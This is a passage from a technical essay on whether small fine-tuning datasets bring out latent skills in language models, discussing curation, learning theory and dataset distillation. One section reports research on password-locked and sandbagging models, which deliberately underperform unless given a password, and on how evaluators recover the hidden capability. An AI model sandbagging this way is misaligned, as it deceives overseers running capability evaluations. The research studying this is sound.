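The relationship between score and number of examples depends on the model being trained. A separate set of fits by Raghavendra and colleagues implies that Llama 3 8B would need about 6,000 examples to reach 60% on GSM8K, while the 70B version would need about 300. Small reasoning datasets show the same dependence. In the s1 study, a thousand traces raised a 32B model's AIME24 score by 23 points, but a 7B model trained on 17,000 traces in the OpenThoughts project scored 14.3%, no better than the 15.0% it started with. A single limit on the number of examples would therefore affect these models very differently.

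Larger student models also improve with more data. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 random examples, and every score rose at each step. The hundredfold increase added 4.1 points on GPQA Diamond but only 0.9 on MMLU-Pro.

More data usually also means more training. Raoof and colleagues gave their 8B student seven passes over every dataset, so the model trained on 100,000 examples received ten times as many updates as the one trained on 10,000. Li and colleagues varied the number of passes between six and ten, but their largest run still processed 400 times as many examples as their smallest, counting repeats. Extra updates alone could explain part of either curve. But when Raoof and colleagues grew their dataset with repeated tasks, which also increased the amount of training, they gained almost nothing.

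The mix of data can matter more than the number of examples. Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on 10,000 examples from each of 95 task sources, and scores on the SWE-bench sample ranged from 0% to 32.3%. The best source on that test beat their final mixture, which scored 26.3% with three times the data. In another of their experiments, training on 9,859 long recordings produced a score of 24.7%, compared with 19.3% for 14,470 randomly chosen recordings with the same total number of tokens. The long recordings averaged almost 15,000 tokens, about 20 times the length of a LIMA example.

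### What continued gains refute

Raghavendra and colleagues take the SAH to include the claim that a small number of examples can saturate performance on a task, which is false for most of the tasks above. Zhou and colleagues' original corollary was weaker. They claimed only that a small set could tune a model well enough, and did not define "well enough".

Whether a small set is enough depends on the score one has in mind, so supporters and critics need to fix a target before they can disagree about anything definite. Solving the power law for $D$ gives $D = (P/a)^b$. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, this gives:

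| Target accuracy | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | about 250 |
| 50% | about 1,400 |
| 60% | about 5,500 |
| 70% | about 18,000 |

The last figure exceeds the 7,500 examples available for that task, so it is an extrapolation. Every row uses the same model and task, yet a supporter of the hypothesis could cite the first row and a critic the last. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by including the target score in their formal definition.

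Even with a fixed target, needing many examples does not show that the skill was absent, because a base model may solve a type of problem occasionally and need thousands of examples to do so reliably. Lambert, whose elicitation theory allows for this, compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which teams start with a new chassis and engine and spend the year improving the rest of the car. On this view, bringing out a base model's potential takes long, skilled work, so scores should keep rising with more and better data.

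This reply is compatible with any result. If both a plateau and a steady climb count as elicitation, the shape of the curve is no longer evidence about where the skill came from. Testing the theory requires a separate measurement, such as repeated attempts by the base model or tests on subjects missing from the training data.

There is some evidence of the second kind. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 82.2% on MATH500 after training on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, but only 67.5% after training on a random sample of 100,000 from NaturalThoughts. On GPQA Diamond the order reversed, with 37.8% for OpenThoughts3 and 42.5% for NaturalThoughts. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker mathematics results of NaturalThoughts to its questions, which mostly don't resemble those in mathematics benchmarks. If large datasets only brought out a general habit of careful reasoning, the subject of the examples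 should matter less than it did here. The later gains seem to come at least partly from practice on particular kinds of problem.

Raoof and colleagues' work on agents supports the same conclusion. RL can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces at least sometimes. When they applied it directly to Qwen3-8B, the score on the SWE-bench sample fell from 5.3% to 1.0%, although the score on a set of terminal tasks rose from 1.3% to 7.8%. When they first fine-tuned the model on recordings from a stronger one, the SWE-bench score rose to 23.7%, and RL then raised it to 35.7%. The model learned something from the recordings that it did not learn from RL alone. Whether that was just the right way to issue commands or a method for tracking down bugs can't be determined from the scores alone.

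## What curation and difficulty add to a small dataset

LIMA, s1 and LIMO each used about a thousand examples, which researchers selected from a far larger pool. An evaluator needs to know how much of the gain came from that selection before crediting all of it to the model.

### How the researchers chose

Zhou and colleagues took 400 of LIMA's 1,000 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of 179 question-and-answer sites. Half covered science and technology, and half covered other subjects. They sampled in a way that kept the largest sites from dominating. Within each site, they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if it had a score of at least 10. They then used software to remove answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, or written in the first person, and answers that mentioned other answers.

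Another 200 examples were wikiHow articles, with the opening "This article" changed to "The following answer". The researchers picked 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit by hand, because the most popular replies there are often jokes. They wrote 200 answers themselves, usually starting by acknowledging the question, and lightly edited 50 tasks from an existing collection to match that style. Almost all of these rules concern the form of an answer, and only the votes of a site's users gave any sign of whether it was right.

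Muennighoff and colleagues started s1K, the training set for s1, with a pool of 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems from websites. The rest included old AIME problems, Olympiad questions in several sciences, and 182 probability questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in statistics. Gemini wrote a trace for every question, and the researchers cut the pool in stages.

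| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Full pool | 59,029 |
| Drop questions on which the Gemini service failed | 54,116 |
| Drop questions with formatting faults, such as missing images | 51,581 |
| Drop questions that the student or a smaller Qwen model solved | 24,496 |
| Sample for variety of subject | 1,000 |

In the last stage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions by field. The software picked a field at random, then a question within it, favouring those with long traces, and repeated this until it had 1,000 questions from 50 fields. The researchers exempted 384 of the final 1,000 from the later filters because they trusted the datasets those questions came from.

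Ye and colleagues built LIMO by filtering tens of millions of mathematics problems. They first discarded those that a small Qwen mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. DeepSeek-R1 and other strong reasoning models then tried the rest repeatedly, and the team kept only the problems these models often failed. After balancing the fields and removing near-duplicates, the team had 817 problems. They gathered solutions from official answer keys, human experts and several models, discarded those with wrong answers, and read the rest together to identify what the good ones had in common. The best solutions used more words on the hard steps and checked intermediate results often. The team then used rules and a language model to pick one solution for each problem.

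### Chosen sets against random ones

To find out what the filtering was worth, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same student on other sets of 1,000 from the same pool.

| Training set | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly across fields | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| s1K | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |

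Training on the random set raised the MATH500 score by 6.6 points, compared with 9.0 for s1K. The gap was wider on AIME24 (10.0 versus 23.3 points) and GPQA Diamond (3.0 versus 8.6). Both sets used traces from Gemini, so the difference comes from which questions the researchers chose and the traces attached to them.

That difference is uncertain. Only four problems separate 36.7% from 50.0% on AIME24, and on MATH500 the 95% interval for the random set runs from 4.8 points worse than s1K to no worse. The evidence against selecting for variety alone is stronger, because the interval for the evenly spread set on AIME24 runs from 10 to 40 points worse than s1K. Sampling every field equally probably gave that set less competition mathematics. A fourth set, of the 1,000 longest traces, did better than s1K on GPQA Diamond (59.6%) and worse on MATH500 (90.4%).

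Zhou and colleagues also compared training sets of 2,000 examples each, using the same small model and ChatGPT grading as in their test of dataset size. Filtered Stack Exchange answers beat unfiltered ones by half a point on the six-point scale. They also beat wikiHow articles, which were just as polished but all answered "how to" questions. The researchers took this as a sign that variety in the prompts matters, but conceded that the two sites differ in other ways. Since the filters mostly enforced length and tone, and the grading scale rewarded layout, the half-point gain from filtering is mainly evidence that examples with a consistent form teach a consistent form, as the SAH predicts.

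A much simpler rule can compete with careful curation. Zhao and colleagues selected the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, without judging their quality, and a model trained on them beat one trained on LIMA's examples. GPT-3.5 had scored most of those 1,000 examples at 3.5 out of 5, well below the 4.5 that AlpaGasus, an earlier attempt to filter the same data, had required. Length alone can't explain the result, because LIMA's examples are more than twice as long on average. The judges, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, weren't simply preferring longer answers either. They still preferred the model trained on the longest Alpaca examples when Zhao and colleagues made two rival models write at least 150 tokens, which made all the answers about equally long.

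Their next experiment suggests that how the examples are written matters more than which ones are chosen. They had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite the same 1,000 responses, then had a language model judge how often each Llama 2 7B model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's. Training on all 52,000 Alpaca examples gave a win rate of 2.74%. Using only the 1,000 longest raised it by 0.42 points to 3.16%, and rewriting those raised it by another 2.84 points to 6.00%. Some of the gain from rewriting may come from GPT-3.5 being a stronger model.

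### Hard problems or long traces

To test the effect of difficulty, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned their student model on three sets of 500 problems: easy competition problems, harder ones, and past AIME problems, all with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The model trained on AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME24, an improvement of 16 points from changing only the problems. Practice on the same kind of exam may explain part of this, but that model also did best on MATH500 (91.2%), whose problems are more like those in the other two sets. If the 16 points are the gap between the hardest and easiest sets, training on the easiest set still raised the student's AIME24 score from 16.5% to about 35%.

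LIMO also varied the solutions while keeping the problems fixed. For 500 of its problems, it sorted the available solutions into five levels, from bare lists of steps to detailed working with frequent checks. The model trained on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME24 and about 12 points higher on MATH500 than the model trained on the worst.

Answer length probably explains much of this gap. Models trained on the two lowest levels wrote answers averaging 230 and 445 tokens, while those trained on the upper three averaged between 4,700 and 5,300. The lowest levels taught the student to answer almost at once. Ye and colleagues saw the same effect at a larger scale, where training on 100,000 NuminaMath examples with conventional worked solutions cut the student's AIME24 score from 16.5% to 6.5%. But scores also rose from the third level to the fifth, although answer lengths were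 similar, so the organisation of the reasoning seems to have mattered too.

Hard problems usually have long traces, so LIMO's difficulty test can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of length. In *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) matched trace length and varied difficulty. In the first comparison, each easy example joined two unrelated problems, such as how long 48 blacksmiths need to shoe 60 horses and how many hot dogs are left over after packing. Each hard example was a single problem with a trace of similar length. A 32B student scored 33.3% on AIME24 whether it trained on the easy or the hard examples. In the second comparison, a 7B student scored 13.3% after training on easy multi-part problems and 10.0% after training on hard ones, a difference of one question.

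Shen and colleagues then kept difficulty constant and trained in four runs of 300 examples each, with traces of 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 tokens. From the shortest traces to the longest, MATH500 rose from 87.6% to nearly 93%, or a little under two points per doubling, and GPQA Diamond rose from 56.9% to over 63%. A cutoff of 500 examples would have counted all four runs as equally light, even though the amount of text grew from about 450,000 tokens to 3.6 million.

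They also built a set of 1,000 examples. Of these, 800 were random pairs of problems from the OpenThoughts data, joined until they reached about 32,000 tokens, and the other 200 were drawn at random from the successor to s1K. The 32B student trained on this set scored 95.6% on MATH500 and 71.1% on GPQA Diamond. LIMO, whose examples were selected from tens of millions of problems, scored 94.8% and 66.7%. The two teams may have used different test settings, so the ranking is unreliable, but random selection with a large amount of R1-written text was at least competitive with careful selection.

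Later work partly supports selecting traces by length. *Select2Reason* (2025) recommends taking the longest traces as a rule that needs little compute, and warns that short ones can make a model worse. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) also found that training on the longest traces worked better than training on the shortest, but the longest traces contained redundant and noisy steps, and a more selective method beat them. According to *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), asking a strong model to rate the difficulty of each question works better than measuring length.

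A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describes evidence that accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer. The best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. Some recent methods remove questions that are too hard for the student. If the best dataset depends on the student in this way, the examples alone can't determine whether a dataset is good, and a curator who knows the student has an advantage.

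### Wrong answers and scrambled steps

According to its grading model, only 53.6% of s1K's answers were correct, and the successor set reached only 63.0%. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* tests more directly which parts of a trace matter. The researchers damaged 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, in various ways and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

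| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |

Traces with mostly nonsense arithmetic could still produce more than half of the gain, so the student was probably not learning mathematical facts from them. Its arithmetic must have come from earlier training. The set with wrong answers needs a little more caution, because the questions QwQ got wrong were probably harder than average, and their difficulty may have made up for some of the errors.

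Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain, even though every sentence was still there. Deleting two thirds of the steps produced a student that had the mannerisms of careful reasoning but a lower average score, 53.5%. It wrote about nine times as many tokens as before training and used words like "wait" 45 times as often.

The traces were therefore useful because of the order of the work: trying an approach, checking it, and going back when it failed. This order is more than style in LIMA's sense, and supporters of the SAH have to stretch the word "format" to cover it. However, the student could have seen this kind of procedure many times in pretraining and rarely used it. The experiment rules out the explanations that the traces taught arithmetic or only surface wording, but it leaves open whether the procedure was new to the student.

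### What a teacher can do with two examples

Learning theory explains precisely why chosen examples can teach more than random ones. Suppose there are 1,000 boxes in a row. The boxes are empty up to some point, and every box after that contains a coin. The learner has to find the first box with a coin.

If the coins begin at box 617, a teacher who knows this needs to open only two boxes, 616 (empty) and 617 (a coin). Any guess that fits both boxes must be right. Without a teacher, a learner who can choose which boxes to open can start near the middle and halve the remaining range each time, which takes about ten boxes. A learner who sees boxes in random order must see both 616 and 617 to be certain, which takes about 667 boxes on average, even without repeats. After 100 random boxes, about 20 starting points are still possible.

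Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, work out the same case for a threshold on a continuous line. To locate the threshold to within 0.001, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, about 10 queries, or 2 examples chosen by a teacher. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general rates. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of random examples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$, while the number of queries grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A teacher needs two examples at any precision.

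The name for the teacher's number is the teaching dimension. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define it for a set $C$ of rules that the learner considers possible:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|$$

Here $T(c)$ contains every sequence of labelled examples that fits the rule $c$ and no other rule in $C$, and $|\tau|$ is the length of a sequence. The formula finds the shortest such sequence for each rule and gives the length of the longest of these. For the boxes, that length is 2. Goldman and Kearns require the sequence to work for any learner that fits its examples. Otherwise teacher and learner could agree on a code in which opening box 617 means "617".

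The two boxes supply about 10 bits of information ($\log_2 1000 \approx 10$), because they pick out one of about a thousand places where the coins could begin. The labels "empty" and "coin" are the same wherever the boundary falls, so the information is in the choice of boxes. Someone who counted the examples and assumed they were drawn at random would conclude that the learner must have known nearly everything beforehand.

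A learner's prior knowledge also reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose a different learner knows that either all 1,000 boxes contain coins or exactly one is empty. To teach that all are full, the teacher has to open every box, because any unopened one might be empty. If the learner already knew that exactly one box was empty, but not which, the teacher would only have to open that box. Ruling out a single possibility cuts the teaching dimension from 1,000 to 1. Pretraining presumably rules out many possibilities in the same way, and this is the sound part of the argument that few examples imply latent skill. But a small teaching set can result from a knowledgeable learner, a knowledgeable teacher, or both, and its size doesn't show which.

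A good teacher also needs to know how the student learns. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the student must learn the slope of a line through the origin. If the true slope is 2, the single point $x = 1$, $y = 2$ is enough for a student that fits lines in the ordinary way. A student that pulls its estimates towards zero might get a slope of 1 from the same point. The teacher can compensate by showing it the false point $x = 1$, $y = 4$, which leads it to a slope of 2.

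The people who assembled LIMA, s1K and LIMO were not ideal teachers in this sense. They didn't know the weights they were aiming for, and fine-tuning adjusts weights gradually rather than ruling out hypotheses. The theory shows how much selection can achieve in principle, and the comparisons with random sets suggest that it achieved much less in these cases. But Muennighoff and colleagues did use knowledge of their student when they removed the questions it could solve, which concentrated s1K on the ones it failed. They acknowledge that this filter may suit their own setup best.

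### Effort and information

The amount of work that goes into a dataset doesn't determine how much information it contains. Finding the six-digit code to a safe by trying every possibility may take weeks, but passing the code on takes only about 20 bits, because there are a million possible codes and $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$. Similarly, when a researcher trains on 16 different sets and keeps the best, the choice contains at most 4 bits of information, however much work the 16 runs took.

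The same calculation puts a limit on what the choice of examples can convey. The number of ways to choose $k$ items from $n$ is $\binom{n}{k}$, so naming one particular choice takes $\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$ bits:

$$\log_2 \binom{59{,}029}{1{,}000} \approx 7{,}300 \qquad\qquad \log_2 \binom{10{,}000{,}000}{817} \approx 12{,}300$$

The first figure, roughly 900 bytes, is for s1K. The second, roughly 1,500 bytes, is for LIMO if its pool held 10 million problems. Both are about as long as a few paragraphs of plain text. If LIMO's pool held 50 million problems, its figure would be about 14,200 bits. None of these figures depends on how many models tried each problem or how long the researchers spent reading solutions.

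Even these figures overstate the curators' contribution, because much of a selection is chance. Naming a random set of 1,000 also takes 7,300 bits, and those bits contain no information about mathematics. s1K's difficulty filter kept a little under half of the questions that reached it, which provides about 1.1 bits of information for each question that passed, or roughly 660 bits for the 616 questions the researchers hadn't exempted. The final sampling was random, with weights. Zhao and colleagues' rule is shorter still, since anyone who has the Alpaca data can rebuild their set by taking the 1,000 longest responses.

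Recent selection methods support the distinction because they get good results with much less computation. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) describes a method that selects varied traces from about 2.1 million solutions in three hours on an ordinary server without GPUs. Baselines that ran a 7B or 8B model over every candidate took 64 to 232 GPU-hours and did worse. The method's mean scores were 1.2% to 10.8% higher than those of the baselines, including random selection from the same pool, so even random selection was at most about a tenth behind. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) selects 1,000 examples after reading only the opening tokens of each trace, which reduces the text to process by 91%.

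These bit counts assume someone who already has the pool, including the traces. The student model doesn't have the pool and receives only the selected text. The traces in s1K total about five million tokens. If each token carried only a tenth of a bit that the student lacked, the traces would convey 500,000 bits, nearly 70 times the most that the choice of questions could convey. That rate is invented, but the traces would still convey more than the choice of questions if it were ten times lower.

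Effort counts when its results end up in the text. An expert who spends a week on a proof and writes it down gives the student the results of that week. R1's traces contain the methods that survived its long training. The 200 answers that Zhou and colleagues wrote by hand and the solutions that LIMO's human experts supplied also contain the results of their writers' work, but the hours spent rejecting other examples mostly don't show up in the text.

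### What sensitivity to curation implies about latency

On AIME24, training on a thousand random traces from a strong teacher improved the student's score less than half as much as training on a thousand chosen ones. If the skill were already present, one might expect almost any reasonable demonstration to bring it out. The chosen set also favoured questions the student had failed and supplied a stronger model's attempts at them. To a sceptic of latent capability, this looks like tutoring on weak points, which is how people teach skills that a student lacks.

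But performance on a latent skill can also depend heavily on the examples, because bad ones can hide the skill. The student in the scrambling experiments clearly had the skill before training, when it solved 84.8% of MATH500, but it solved only 5.4% after training on traces with random digits. Training on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions lowered LIMO's student from 79.4% to 59.2% on the same benchmark, probably because it learned to answer too briefly. If some sets suppress a skill, part of the gap between a good set and a poor one reflects the harm done by the poor one rather than what the good one taught.

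Choosing which examples to include adds only a few thousand bits of information, too few to contain a course in competition mathematics. This is also evidence that the capability was already latent, but weaker evidence than it might seem. Choosing hard questions changes which traces the student trains on, and those traces could teach it more than the ones it would have seen otherwise.

The random set produced nearly three quarters of s1K's gain on MATH500, where the student already solved 84% of the problems, but 43% of the gain on AIME24, where the student had solved 27%. This pattern would appear if most of the MATH500 gain came from a general habit of working at length, which any long traces can demonstrate, while the hardest problems needed something more specific. The evidence is weak because AIME24 has 30 problems and MATH500 scores above 90% can't differ by much.

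Curation also changes how much a success or failure should shift an evaluator's belief that a skill was latent, as the earlier application of Bayes' rule shows. Careful selection makes a gain more likely whether or not the model already had the skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a random set would produce a gain in 60% of models with a latent skill and 5% of models without it, while a curated set would do so in 90% and 20%. A gain then multiplies the odds that the skill was latent by 12 if the set was random, but by only 4.5 if it was curated. A failure multiplies the odds that the skill was absent by 8 if the set was curated, compared with about 2.4 if it was random.

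By this reasoning, s1's 1,000 randomly selected questions are better evidence of latent skill than its 1,000 curated ones, even though they produced a smaller gain. The random set was not filtered for difficulty or variety, and training on it still raised the MATH500 score by 6.6 points. Its reasoning traces came from a stronger model, though, so the evidence is weaker than if the student model had written them itself.

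## Controlled cases where the answer is known in advance

Nobody can independently check whether s1's student model could already do competition mathematics before its thousand training examples, so s1 is a poor case for judging the example-count cutoff. Like a diagnostic test, the cutoff can be checked for reliability on cases where the answer is already known. Researchers have created such cases by hiding a skill in a model, by starting from a network that had never seen the task, and by controlling every sentence of the pretraining text.

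The result is positive when a model gains a skill after fine-tuning on a small set of examples, and an evaluator who applies the cutoff calls that skill latent. The result is a false positive if the examples taught the skill, and a false negative if the skill was latent but the examples failed to bring it out. The earlier application of Bayes' rule already includes both error rates. The chance of a gain when the skill is absent is the false-positive rate, and the chance of a gain when it is latent is one minus the false-negative rate.

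### Skills hidden on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills in pretrained models with 7 billion weights. Each model imitated a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Its performance with the password gave the researchers an upper bound for comparison. They then fine-tuned the models without using the password. The four main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, and explaining bugs in code.

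On tasks with long answers, training on one good demonstration for many passes was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than 4. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter demonstration contains less information than a full answer and is easier to memorise. An evaluator using a cutoff of 50 examples would have classed the hidden coding skill as latent and the hidden exam knowledge as absent, although both were known to be present.

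The examples also restored skills they did not demonstrate. Training on 512 problems from one branch of mathematics recovered performance on the other branches. In a model whose coding and mathematics skills were both hidden, demonstrations of one skill could restore the other.

The false negatives came mostly from poor demonstrations, and adding more of them did not help. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, surpassed Llama 7B but often remained far below the ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had evaluated Claude 3 for some dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, and that the Llama 7B result weakens what such an evaluation can show. Models trained to explain faults in code also fell short of the ceiling, even though the reference explanations were correct, probably because those explanations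 were hard to imitate. Demonstrations in the style the model uses when given the password brought it close to the ceiling, but an outside evaluator could not normally get them.

Rewarding correct answers, without any demonstrations, often worked too. It worked less well for mathematics, because the weak model being imitated was so bad at it that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. Training on one good worked solution did better there, even though the reward method used thousands of graded attempts.

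### One demonstration, ten models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) again tried training on a single demonstration in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a follow-up with larger models. Some of their ten models had a hidden skill and the others did not. For each task, they picked a problem that the model had struggled with, had Claude Opus 4 solve it, and fine-tuned the model on that one solution for many passes. This restored every hidden skill.

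Training on a single demonstration often raised scores by more than the password did. On one task, a model gained 36 percentage points from the demonstration but only 13 from the password. Models with no hidden capability also improved, in two cases by 10 points on a reasoning or science benchmark. The researchers kept whichever training pass scored best on the test, so some of these gains are probably luck.

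A 10-point gain in an honest model is a false positive in a test for deliberately hidden skills, and it led the researchers to wrongly conclude that one such model had one. The same gain may well be a true positive in a test for any ability the model had but wasn't showing. A single worked solution can't contain the answers to a whole science exam, so the improvement must have come mostly from what the model already knew.

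Tic-tac-toe is a clearer example of an evaluation error. After one demonstration, most of the models won nearly every game, because the opponent always replied in the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. The models had learned one sequence of moves, but an evaluator looking only at the score would conclude that they could play tic-tac-toe all along. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models are too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

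### Why a hidden skill may be an easy case

These experiments show that fine-tuning on good demonstrations rarely fails to bring out a skill that earlier fine-tuning has hidden. A skill that a model has never expressed may be harder to bring out.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) examined the internals of models trained on tasks whose every step was known. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying capability. It usually added a small transformation on top, which they call a "wrapper", that made the capability seem to have changed. When they fine-tuned a model again on a task that needed the original capability, the model began using it after only a few updates.

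A password may be just such a wrapper, so Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with a toy task. Small models with 18 million weights learned to apply a series of simple functions to four symbols. Some learned the skill first and were then fine-tuned to hide it. Others trained from the start on data in which the full skill appeared only with the password. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to recover to the same level, but the number was still small, which suggests that the main results aren't just an effect of thin wrappers.

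Even the toy models had practised the full skill thousands of times with the password present. The researchers also gave the larger models extra training to make them good at each task before hiding the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that this made the skills more "salient", or easier to bring out, than naturally hidden ones. A base model that picked up a skill from scattered pretraining text and never had a reason to use it could easily need many more than one demonstration. The false-negative rate for password-locked models is therefore probably a lower limit on the rate for natural cases.

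### Ten images that teach a network to read digits

To measure false positives, a researcher needs a model that certainly lacks the skill. The simplest choice is an untrained network with random weights.

*Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) used a small image network whose random starting weights were known. Before training, the network recognised 12.9% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, about what guessing would achieve. After training on ten synthetic images, one for each digit, it recognised 93.8%. Full training on all 60,000 real images gives about 99%.

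The ten images were not photographs of anyone's handwriting. The researchers computed them, pixel by pixel, for this particular network. Call the network's starting weights $\theta_0$ and the ten images $\tilde{x}$. One step of ordinary training on the images produces new weights:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \tilde{\eta}\,\nabla_{\theta_0}\,\ell(\tilde{x}, \theta_0)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the network's error and $\tilde{\eta}$ is the size of the step. Usually the data are fixed and the algorithm looks for good weights. Wang and colleagues fixed the starting weights and looked for good data:

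$$\tilde{x}^*,\,\tilde{\eta}^* = \arg\min_{\tilde{x},\,\tilde{\eta}}\ \ell(x, \theta_1)$$

where $x$ is the full set of real digits. In practice the calculation is a loop:

1. Start with ten images of random pixels, labelled 0 to 9.
2. Train the network on them for one step.
3. Measure the trained network's error on real digits.
4. Work out how a small change to each pixel would have altered that error, and adjust every pixel, and the step size, to reduce it.
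5. Put the network back to its starting weights and repeat from step 2.

Step 4 is possible because the new weights depend smoothly on the pixels, so gradients can be computed back through the training step with the same calculus used to train a network. For the MNIST result, the network went over the finished images three times.

The finished images look like random noise to a person. The loop tuned all 7,840 of their pixel values using 60,000 real examples and the exact weights of the student. This makes it close to the ideal teacher in the theory of teaching dimension, who knows both the material to be taught and the student.

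So ten examples can give a network a broad skill it did not have before. The safe combination example showed this only for a single fact, whereas this network could read digits it had never seen, in many people's handwriting. It would also pass the transfer check suggested earlier, because it was trained on noise and tested on real handwriting.

### What the images owe to the weights

Curators of ordinary datasets can't tailor examples to a model's exact starting weights, and the experiments show how much this matters. When Wang and colleagues computed images to work for any random starting weights, they needed ten per digit and reached an average accuracy of 79.5%. The same number of images computed for known starting weights reached 96.6%. A hundred real images picked at random gave 68.6%, and the average image of each digit gave 77.1%, so without known starting weights the computed images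 lost most of their advantage over simple alternatives.

The pattern is even clearer for pretrained networks. Wang and colleagues used 100 images to adapt networks trained on photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits.

| Training images | Accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|
| None | 51.6% |
| 100 real images at random | 84.6% |
| 100 computed images, weights unknown | 85.2% |
| 100 computed images, weights known | 96.2% |

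Without access to the weights, the computed images were no better than ordinary ones. The paper also proves that, for a simple linear model, matching full training in one step from any starting weights requires at least as many examples as the data have dimensions, which would be 784 for MNIST-sized images.

Later methods depend less on one set of starting weights. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation* (2023), many algorithms average over possible starting weights so that the images suit more than one network. In *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022), Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues record how the weights of "expert" networks change during training on the real data, then adjust the synthetic images until training on them moves a network along a similar path. Their method also works on larger pictures, with as few as one image per category.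 *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports accuracies between 50.6% and 74.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, using one to 50 synthetic images per category. According to the same paper, synthetic sets are still far from replacing the real data on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

Dataset distillation shows that a small set of examples can give a model a skill it lacked. But it uses gradients to make small adjustments to those examples, which LIMA's curators could not do with words, so it provides little evidence about how often ordinary small datasets teach new skills.

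One result is closer to ordinary fine-tuning because the student was already pretrained. Wang and colleagues took AlexNet, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and adapted it to new sets of photographs using one image per category. On a set of common objects, it reached 70.8% accuracy with computed images and 19.4% with random real ones, against 75.6% after fine-tuning on the full dataset. On a set of 200 bird species, it reached 38.8% with computed images, 7.1% with random real ones and 41.2% with the full dataset. AlexNet already had most of the visual features it needed, and one computed image per category was enough to put them to use. An evaluator who used one ordinary picture of each bird species would have recorded a failure, even though the same pretrained weights and the same number of computed images nearly matched fine-tuning on the full dataset.

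### Ordinary examples and absent skills

The random real images that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline are a better test of the cutoff than the computed ones. Training on a hundred of them, ten of each digit, brought randomly initialized networks to 68.6% accuracy on average. Nobody had selected the images carefully, and a hundred is a tenth of the size of LIMA's dataset. An evaluator using a cutoff of 1,000 examples would have called digit recognition a latent skill of these networks, even though they had no earlier training on digits.

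The same paper shows that the skill came from the examples, which alone contained enough information to do most of the task. It tested a nearest-neighbour program, which has no pretraining and gives each new picture the label of the most similar examples. With 100 random images, the program scored 71.5%, slightly more than the neural networks.

On CIFAR-10, a hundred random photographs took the networks to only 21.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%, and the nearest-neighbour program reached 18.8%. A hundred pictures of aeroplanes, cats and ships cover very little of how such things can look, so the cutoff would have given roughly the right answer. The false-positive rate evidently depends on the task. For digits it is so high that a gain is almost no evidence of what the network knew, but for photographs it is much lower, and a large gain from 100 ordinary examples would be strong evidence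 of earlier learning.

Pretraining on something related makes the false positives harder to spot. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses a simple network that learns some features of its input in pretraining and is then fine-tuned on a task that needs one more. The paper proves that fine-tuning can add the missing feature while leaving the old ones intact, using a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, the number of input dimensions. One new unit has about $d$ weights to set, so this is close to the fewest examples one could hope for. Pretraining helped the network generalise even though it had not taught the new feature, much as playing the violin helps someone learn the piano.

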